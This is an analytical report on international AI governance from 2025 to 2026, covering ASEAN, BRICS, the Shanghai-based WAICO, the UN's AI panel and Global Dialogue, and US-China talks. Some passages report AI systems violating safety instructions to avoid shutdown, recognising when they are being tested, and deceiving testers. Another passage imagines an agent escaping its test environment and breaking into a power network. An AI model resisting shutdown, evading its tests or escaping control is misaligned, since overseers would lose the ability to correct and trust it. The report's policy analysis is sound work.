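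### Consensus and non-interference

ASEAN's charter, in force since 2008, bases decisions on "consultation and consensus", as APEC does, and makes non-interference in members' internal affairs a principle. On AI safety, differences in members' abilities matter as much as differences of opinion. Singapore has an AI safety institute, while Timor-Leste became a member only at the summit that adopted the declaration. Several members could not carry out a duty to test frontier models, so the leaders had a good practical reason to write about training and shared practice instead.

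The principle of non-interference mostly limits the network's ability to check members' AI systems. If the network published an uninvited review of an AI system used by one member's police, that government could complain of interference. The other members would have little reason to defend the network, since their own police's systems might be reviewed next. A voluntary network avoids this problem because each government decides what to submit and can ignore the advice it receives.

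ASEAN's agreement on haze suggests that a treaty would not necessarily have achieved more. Members signed it in 2002, after smoke from forest fires in Indonesia had repeatedly spread to neighbouring countries. Indonesia did not ratify it until 2014, and it contains no penalties.

On finance, however, the same governments accept regular scrutiny. AMRO, an office in Singapore, monitors the economies of ASEAN's members, China, Japan and South Korea. It began in 2011 as a company and became a treaty-based organisation in 2016. These governments had promised one another emergency loans, and a lender wants to know whether a borrower is in trouble. Members of the AI network have nothing comparable to gain or lose. If the network controlled something they wanted, such as access to expensive testing equipment, they might agree to more openness in return.

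### The BRICS statement at Rio

BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July 2025 and covered AI in two texts, the general *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) and a separate Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence. Sun (2025) noted in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* that the separate statement was BRICS leaders' first consensus text on the subject. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

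The BRICS leaders wanted global governance of AI "with the United Nations at its core", as quoted in MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025). This would appeal to BRICS countries because they all have a seat in the General Assembly, but none belongs to the G7, which wrote the most detailed code for AI developers. The phrase doesn't specify which part of the United Nations should act or what powers it should have. The month after the summit, the General Assembly agreed to create its own dialogue on AI.

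The other main themes were development and sovereignty. D'Auria reported that the leaders wanted every country, rich or poor, to have fair and open access to AI. *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*, in The Guardian Nigeria, describes their proposed framework as based on "sovereignty, development and ethical responsibility". An appeal to sovereignty can support different policies. Brazil could cite it to justify regulating American technology companies, and a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens could cite it to reject foreign criticism.

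The general declaration is brief on safety. The leaders wrote that governance of AI "should mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries", as quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025), but gave no examples of the risks in that sentence. Brazil, China and India had been willing to name such dangers in another setting, when they endorsed the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm less than two years before. Access took priority in Rio, as it did at India's AI summit the following year.

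According to *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), the leaders also backed open-source AI and the global sharing of technology and knowledge. Access and safety conflict most directly over open models. A country without a frontier developer gains a great deal from a model it can download, adapt and run on its own machines, because no foreign company or government can switch it off. For the same reason, nobody can recall the model if it helps with cyberattacks, and users with modest skills can often remove its safeguards. At Chengdu a year later, APEC's ministers at least asked for "strong security assurance" in open models.

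### From Li Qiang's proposal to a signed agreement

In Shanghai on 26 July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He also presented a thirteen-point plan for governing AI, which stressed cooperation on safety among other subjects, according to an essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Xi Jinping raised the WAICO proposal with APEC's leaders at Gyeongju that November, but they did not include it in their joint texts.

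China did not need their consent, because any group of willing states can found an organisation among themselves. A new United Nations agency would have required broad agreement in a body where the United States has great influence. In June 2026, CGTN (2026) still described Shanghai as the "tentatively planned" seat. On 16 July, 29 states signed the founding agreement there and confirmed it as the seat.

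The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African states. Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan also signed, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds Malaysia and South Africa, and describes all 29 as Global South countries, although the term fits Belarus and Serbia only loosely.

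Eight more countries signed at the end of July, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. One further signature had brought the total to 38 by 9 November, when the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted the foreign ministry's figure. At least six of the eleven BRICS members have signed. India, which held the BRICS chair in 2026, decided not to join, according to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained*.

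The organisation is outside the United Nations system, which is awkward for the BRICS members that had asked a year earlier for the UN to be at the core. China says the two are compatible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and the agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, but neither gives the UN any authority over it.

### Attending, signing and joining

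Reports of support for WAICO mix acts with very different legal effects. A government that welcomes the organisation in a communiqué, or sends a minister to hear about it, has made at most a non-binding commitment. A government that signs the agreement helps found the organisation, but it normally still has to ratify or accept an agreement of this kind before it is legally bound.

| Act | Who had done it | Legal effect |
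|---|---|---|
| Sending representatives to the Shanghai conference in July 2026 | 102 countries and international organisations | None |
| Signing the founding agreement | 38 states by 9 November 2026 | Founding membership; usually not yet bound by the full text |
| Ratifying or accepting the agreement | China on 6 November and Russia by 18 November, at least | Consent to be legally bound |

The attendance figure, from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), includes ASEAN's secretary-general, who spoke at the conference. Brunei, Indonesia and Vietnam joined as states, but ASEAN as an organisation did not.

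The agreement has the marks of a treaty that summit communiqués lack, and governments have treated it as more than a political text. Its founders set up an "independent intergovernmental international organization", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's prime minister signed a decree to accept it and told the foreign ministry to notify Beijing, the Russian state outlet Vesti reported.

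Joining therefore creates legal duties, but these are probably about running the organisation, not about how to handle AI. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. CCTV added that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's development of AI and would leave members free to cooperate with others. A member may well have to follow the organisation's procedures and help fund it, but on this description it would not break any rule by leaving a dangerous model untested. The Council of Europe convention is still the only treaty on AI that sets rules of conduct for dealing with it.

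In November 2026 the organisation was not yet running. Xi had announced in July that it had come into being, but in a statement on 9 November the foreign ministry still referred to preparations for setting it up and promised to push for it to start operating.

### What the new organisation plans to do

CCTV described three areas of work for the organisation. The priority is to build members' abilities through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. Finally, it is to support the United Nations and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 UN text on digital cooperation.

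None of the three areas concerns safety directly, though RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the promotion of safe and ethical AI among the organisation's aims. But a new body's work programme is a better guide to its priorities than its aims are, and the Shanghai programme resembles the Gyeongju initiative more than it does the network of safety institutes. The joint research could include work on dangerous capabilities if members asked for it, and China, which has its own frontier developers, could offer considerable expertise.

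### Capacity for the excluded, or a rival bloc

Supporters see these bodies as a way to include states that the leading AI powers have left out. Most members of WAICO have no frontier developer and no safety institute. They did not write the Hiroshima code, and they can't check what a foreign developer tells them about its model. Ethiopia's ministry of innovation described the country's membership as a sign of its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Chatham House quotes Xi's promise at the conference to help close the AI and digital divides.

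Building capacity can also improve safety. A health ministry whose staff know how to test a model is less likely to install one that gives dangerous advice. This argument is stronger for the ASEAN network, which leaders created for safety, than for WAICO, whose planned training could just as easily teach officials to deploy AI faster.

Others see the start of a division into blocs. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes "two divergent paths", one led by China and based on open-source models and development, the other led by the United States and based on export controls. Chatham House thinks China's strategy is to win over the Global South and use its support to shape international norms. It also reports, from a private conversation with a Chinese official, that Beijing wants to expand the organisation's membership greatly. None of the 37 states that had signed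 by the end of July belongs to the G7.

Such a division could do harm because two groups with different testing standards would find it hard to trust each other's results, and a warning about a dangerous model might circulate in one group without reaching the other. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so the division would fall between the two countries that most need a channel for reporting incidents. It could arise without formal rules, since regulators in a country that trains its engineers on Chinese models and buys Chinese equipment will probably find Chinese standards the easiest to adopt.

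There is still little evidence of rival blocs, however. WAICO has published no standards that could conflict with others, and many of its members also belong to other groups. Brazil endorsed the Bletchley declaration, and Indonesia accepted the Seoul ministers' text. The two readings are also partly compatible, because they mostly describe different parties' motives. Ethiopia may want training and China may want influence, and one programme could provide both.

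India's absence suggests that some governments' decisions depend partly on whether they see the organisation as a bloc. India's own summit showed that it wants AI for development as much as any signatory does, so the organisation's stated purpose is very unlikely to have deterred it. Its long rivalry with China and its own ambition to speak for the Global South probably mattered more.

Malaysia may be the first state to test whether a country can belong to both camps. It is to host the ASEAN network, and Chatham House lists it as a founder of the Shanghai organisation. The Kuala Lumpur office could adopt the test methods that Singapore already shares with the international institutes, adopt Chinese ones, or try to make the two comparable. Making them comparable would be the most useful for safety, and would require little more than technical staff and money, which ASEAN's leaders left ministers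 to find.

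## The United Nations: a promise of dialogue that became a standing meeting

In September 2024, world leaders promised a UN forum on the global governance of AI. Diplomats in New York were already negotiating its rules when the BRICS leaders asked, in July 2025, for global governance of AI with the United Nations at its core. The forum first met in Geneva in July 2026. Few other dialogue clauses on AI have such a full public record of what happened between the promise and the meeting.

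### The promise of September 2024

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding text on internet access, data, online safety and AI. The General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024, at a summit of heads of state and government, as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration. Its promises on AI are so general that they would be hard to break. Governments agreed to support training and infrastructure in developing countries, make national approaches to governance more compatible, and promote transparency and human oversight.

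Two other promises were more definite. Governments would establish an independent scientific panel on AI within the United Nations, and they would "initiate" a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Read strictly, "initiate" commits them only to a first meeting. The leaders set no date for either body and did not specify who would sit on the panel. They asked the Assembly's president to appoint two diplomats to lead negotiations on the details, and the two came from Costa Rica and Spain. The leaders also scheduled a high-level review of the Compact for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

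### Resolution 79/325

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the details without a vote, as resolution 79/325. Assembly resolutions are usually only recommendations to member states, but the Assembly can also decide how the UN organises its own work, and the Secretary-General must carry out those decisions. The resolution therefore turned the leaders' promise into an instruction to UN staff, which probably did more than goodwill to ensure that the meeting took place.

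Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. Each year the panel summarises existing research in a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. The Assembly did not give the panel the right to test models or see developers' records.

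The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. The Assembly listed seven subjects for it, beginning with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and including human oversight and open models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary, so the Dialogue normally produces a text that no government has agreed to.

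UN staff must support both bodies "within existing resources", and the Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate. Given the UN's funding crisis, neither body can count on much money.

Both bodies must also avoid military AI, an exclusion that became stricter during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft (UN, 2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. In the fourth revision, dated 17 July (UN, 2025), negotiators extended the limit to all "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly kept that wording. Autonomous weapons, for example, are still left to separate UN talks.

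### The American objection

The United States let the AI resolution pass, though it was evidently willing to oppose a resolution alone that morning. At the same meeting, according to the UN's account, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it.

The United States was less accommodating afterwards. At the United Nations that September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and no other country pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the panel. The result was 117 in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine), while 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported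 the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had links to a state-owned bank. American opposition could have ended the matter in APEC or the G7, but the General Assembly can decide by majority.

Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace argued that the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also quotes Lovelace as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

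Uruguay replied for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, that these countries must have a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI. Spain argued that AI creates an interdependence requiring frameworks "that no State can build by itself". In Geneva that July, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, answered the American complaint more directly. He told delegates that the Dialogue was "not a top-down platform" but a way to connect different national approaches.

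Gill's description fits the resolution. Neither body can adopt a rule, and governments can ignore the panel's report without breaking a promise. The American objection is stronger as a prediction about where the process will lead. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance when it voted against a resolution on military AI. The Assembly has already asked the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, and diplomats often reuse agreed language in texts that make stronger commitments. This is a reason to oppose the Dialogue only if international rules on AI would do more harm than good, which the delegates hardly discussed in February.

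### The panel's first report

The Secretary-General had chosen the panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, China and Germany each have two members. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the panel's term began. The UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

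The panel's language on safety is about as strong as the Bletchley Declaration's. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. To avoid being shut down, AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory settings. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety.

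The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make major decisions but may be too late by the time they have it. Some of the panel's own figures suggest that annual reports may be too infrequent to solve this problem. It cited a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the systems would be able to complete tasks three to eight times as long by the next report.

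In its report, the panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, company codes and standards. It found that these instruments rarely measure real-world effectiveness, and warned that without such measurement governance could become "symbolic".

Panel members had to agree with the report broadly, but not with every point. The report's findings on risk are not entirely independent of the International AI Safety Report, which it cites and with which it shares a chair, so agreement between the two should not count as two separate confirmations. The military exclusion also limits the panel's coverage of a central safety topic, the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. The panel treats this topic as outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain, although the same model could help a terrorist or an army.

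In February, Britain had urged the panel's members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. A week after the report's release, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence. The panel came close to endorsing the UN, its host, when it called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments, scientists and developers. Otherwise the co-chairs avoided recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

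### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part despite its objections, but only at working level. Its speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

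*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reported that in six months of consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The two aims overlap, because a country that cannot evaluate a model has to take the developer's word that it is safe. According to eTrade for all, Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in India, told the meeting that "the lack of oversight capacity" was one of the least discussed divides.

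Secretary-General António Guterres also put safety first among his four priorities, ahead of red lines, capacity and transparency, IISD reported. He called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, according to Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the next day's session on safety. The UN's *Thematic discussion 3* records that session, where most of the opening discussion was about the less contentious subject of making different countries' rules work together.

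Costa Rica made the most concrete proposal. It wanted governments to develop, before the 2027 Dialogue, shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests that work in many languages. Later, countries might recognise one another's testing and certification. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said Japan had been comparing the Hiroshima framework with ASEAN's, working especially with Singapore, and had found many more common points than gaps.

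Syed Ahmed of the software company Infosys was more cautious. He said that "transparency" in an ISO standard means that a model is explainable, whereas in the EU's AI Act it means that a company can supply evidence such as system logs. A company could meet one requirement and still fail the other. Infosys had tried to build an AI model to match such rules and found that a list of shared terms wasn't enough, because someone had to compare the individual controls behind each term.

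In a statement published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Dialogue co-chair Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", presumably a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter. The Geneva meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, as the resolution had provided, but no joint text.

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four "areas of emerging convergence" identified by the co-chairs: AI's promise for development if its risks are also weighed, the need to close divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes but is not one of these areas, though "interoperable approaches", from the same session, appear in the fourth. Frontier models and loss of control appear in none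 of them, although the panel had presented its warning at the opening. The co-chairs may have heard less agreement on those subjects or given more weight to the governments' own ranking.

### What Geneva left for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their task is harder than that of their predecessors, who only had to summarise what others said, because they must hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings", which will feed into the review of the Compact. If they succeed, the process will produce its first negotiated text on AI governance. If they seek consensus, as UN diplomats usually do, the United States will have more influence over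 that text than it had over the panel's appointment.

The Dialogue's future after May is less certain because the resolution is ambiguous. The Assembly decided to convene the Dialogue "annually" and set no final year, but it named places only for 2026 and 2027 and added that it "may" decide on continuation during the review. Participants at a private discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues said the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, which is more definite than the resolution's text. Tanner and colleagues also expect the review to coincide with the New York meeting, but the session that will hold the review opens four months later.

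Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also points to the risk that the UN could give the meeting a lower priority after Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, although the next Secretary-General cannot abolish it because the Assembly created it. The paper sees the most promise in a "Dialogue of Dialogues", a proposal from Geneva to link existing initiatives so that their standards become compatible. This could not bind the United States or China, and would mainly help the countries caught between them.

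### Where the promise became firmer

| Question | Global Digital Compact (2024) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to act? | Governments together, through the UN | The Secretary-General, the 40 panel members and each year's co-chairs |
| What are they to do? | Establish a panel and initiate a dialogue | Produce one report and hold one meeting a year; seek common understandings at the second |
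| By when? | No date | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 |
| Who checks? | The Assembly, in a general review of the Compact | The Assembly, which also hears from the panel up to twice a year |
| What happens next? | The review, from September 2027 | The same review, which may decide whether both bodies continue |

The General Assembly made the promise firmer in a resolution that turned the commitment to "initiate" a dialogue into a yearly meeting with a specified place and maximum length. The resolution also set the panel's size, selection method and task. The UN then kept to the timetable despite the objection of the United States, the country with the most frontier AI developers.

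No government took on a duty about its own AI systems, either in 2024 or afterwards. Only UN officials, scientists and a few diplomats have to act, by producing a report and holding a meeting. A state could attend every session and let its companies release untested models without breaking any promise about the panel or the Dialogue. The Assembly checks whether the panel has done its work, but neither body checks whether countries have acted on the findings.

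The common understandings are the next chance to change this. They could plausibly include Costa Rica's proposal for compatible incident reports, because it mostly requires countries to coordinate. Guterres's proposed common baselines for frontier systems would do more for safety, but they would restrict developers in the United States and China, and the resolution gives neither country a reason to accept those restrictions.

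## The US-China talks on AI

The common baselines that the UN Secretary-General wants for frontier systems would mostly restrict developers in the United States and China. The two governments have also discussed AI risk directly with each other since November 2023, apparently without publishing a joint text on it. Each side issues its own readout of a meeting, so outsiders can be fairly sure of a result only when both readouts include it. A pair of readouts is legally weaker than a summit communiqué, and may not even count as a non-binding agreement under the International Law Commission's definition, which requires a written agreement.

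### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, during the APEC meetings in nearby San Francisco. According to the White House, the two presidents affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. The Chinese readout listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the meeting's results. The Americans stressed the purpose of the talks, while the Chinese stressed that a channel for them existed. The same difference appeared when officials from the two governments later met.

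The United States and China met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table", because it produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans also said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips.

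Both sides had diplomats in charge of these talks. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, played a supporting role. The State Department and the White House's National Security Council jointly led the American team, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety. The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the common explanation that the talks stalled because American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats.

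According to Geopolitechs, China treated AI talks as one pillar of a steadier relationship with the United States, much as it had treated climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing particular risks. Simply holding a meeting could therefore satisfy China, whereas the United States needed results from it.

The change of US government probably did at least as much to stop the talks as the choice of delegates. In August 2024, after the Geneva meeting and a visit by Biden's national security adviser, China announced that the two sides would hold a second round at an appropriate time. Biden left office in January 2025 before that happened. Many people expected the Trump administration to restart the talks, but it was lukewarm about them and concentrated on chips and computing power.

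### The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit in Lima. They affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both the Chinese and American summaries of the meeting included this point, which makes it the best-documented understanding on AI between the two countries before 2026.

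The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before a president decides, other people and machines detect a possible attack, judge whether it is real and prepare a list of options. Either government could use AI for much of this work without breaking the understanding, even if the AI's errors misled a president who had five minutes to decide. The two governments also did not agree on a way to check each other's command systems.

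The United States gave up nothing at Lima, since it had made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022. China's agreement was new. Neither government has much to gain from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, though a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might be tempted to automate retaliation. The statement is useful mainly as reassurance against that fear.

The newsletter AI Safety China wrote in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the Geneva dialogue "produced" the agreement at Lima. The dialogue came first, but it is hard to establish that it led to the agreement. Before the Woodside summit, which took place six months before Geneva, newspapers had reported that the presidents might make such a pledge. The officials who prepare a leaders' meeting could also have written the agreement's wording without the Geneva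 delegations.

Official talks on AI risk then stopped. Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, shortly before the APEC summit in Gyeongju. The Chinese readout listed AI as a promising field for cooperation, alongside subjects such as telecom fraud and infectious diseases, but the two sides did not announce a dialogue on AI.

### Beijing, New York and Washington in 2026

Members of China's policy community were the first to call for reviving the talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for renewed official talks. The next month, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. In Washington, the abilities of a new model seem to have helped the case for talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, explaining in May why the two countries would talk, cited the leap in power of American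 models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is known for its hacking ability. The same week, a Chinese foreign policy institute cited Mythos as evidence that AI risk had become a global issue.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, without saying what it would cover. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, and the American confirmation came in television interviews. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

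Trump was less definite than Bessent. He told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails" but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. This was a fairly accurate description of the situation, in which each government does better by skipping strict tests whatever the other does.

AI Safety China reported that Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. They began in New York on 20 September, about ten weeks after the end of that period. China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the US delegation with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Despite its headline, that report has only one short sentence on AI, after several lines on trade. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*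 (2026) reported that Bessent called the meeting "very successful". Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that the officials had discussed a communication channel for concerns about AI.

China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), though officials had already met in Geneva through a different channel. The new channel removed the 2024 mismatch by putting economic officials in charge on both sides. These officials had already held seven rounds of talks, and both presidents listened to them, but the public accounts mention no AI specialist. The arrangement also placed AI safety in the same talks as tariffs and chips.

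Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. According to the Chinese readout of the White House talks on 24 September, published by Xinhua, Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. He also said that humans should keep control of the technology and that each country should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other, which was probably a complaint about chip controls. In the same readout, Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described the day differently, with Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs.

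Of all the talks in this sequence, the two governments' accounts match most closely on the results of this visit. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, a next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The White House also announced the incident channel.

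The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's announcement used "AI" throughout. In the Chinese readout of their next meeting, Trump spoke of super intelligence and Xi of artificial intelligence, so Beijing seems to treat the term as Trump's own. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so if the two governments defined incidents as those involving super intelligence, an official could argue that a failure of an ordinary model did not need reporting.

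### How the incident channel is meant to work

According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the channel is meant to let each government promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI. He said the wider dialogue is meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, had warned in May that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test environment and broke into an American power company's network, American investigators might trace the intrusion to China and have hours to decide whether the Chinese state had ordered it. A warning from Beijing, with enough technical detail to identify the agent, could stop the United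 States from retaliating and help it shut the agent out.

For this to work, the company must notice the escape and tell its government, officials must judge it serious enough to report, someone must send the message, and someone in Washington must receive it, believe it and know what to do. The governments have explained almost none of these steps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear what counts as serious, whether the recipient must reply, and whether the recipient may use the information against the company.

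The first step could be slow. Bessent said in May that American developers' cooperation with the government had all been voluntary. California's SB-53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but normally gives them 15 days to do so.

A government also needs a reason to send the warning, because admitting an incident is embarrassing and may reveal what its developers can do. Let C be the harm to the government from admitting the incident, L the damage if the other government mistakes it for an attack, and q the probability of that mistake without a warning. If a warning always prevents the mistake, a government gains from sending one when q × L is greater than C. For example, if C were 5 and L were 100, it should warn whenever q is above 5 per cent. The escaped agent in the power network easily justifies a warning, but a model that deceives its testers inside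 a laboratory does not, because the other government will probably never hear of it and q is close to zero. The channel is therefore suited to accidents that cross a border. It is unlikely to carry early signs that developers are losing control of their models, though these would be more valuable for AI safety.

If the recipient believes a warning only half the time, the benefit halves and q has to exceed 10 per cent. The recipient has good reason to doubt it, since a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Agreeing in advance on what evidence a warning should contain would make warnings more credible, and experts who already knew each other's testing methods would find it easier to agree.

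A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more complete than the US-China arrangement. Each side undertook to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and they already had a hotline for urgent messages. The US-China channel has no published definition of which incidents require notification, and no published duty to notify. Even when a hotline exists, one side may refuse to use it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008.

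### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day APEC's leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook. According to the Chinese readout, published by Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. These remarks came at the end of a passage on Taiwan, trade, drugs, migration and telecom fraud. Xi had presented AI to the full APEC meeting as a source of growth. Trump mentioned super intelligence once, after farm products and energy, in a list of fields for closer cooperation.

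The Chinese word Xi used, *anquan*, means both safety and security. EconoTimes used both translations in the same report, with "safety" in the headline and "security risks" beneath it. The ambiguity probably makes agreement easier, because one side can read a proposal as being about unreliable models while the other reads it as being about hackers and spies. But it would become a problem once officials had to decide which incidents to report.

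The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the trip's major achievements.

In the same interview, Bessent also described the understanding more narrowly, as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His broader version covers any decision, including a drone's choice of target, but this one would let a drone choose targets by itself during an operation that a general had approved. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima understanding, because an officer who approves a hundred machine-generated targets in an hour is involved in each decision but may not control any of them.

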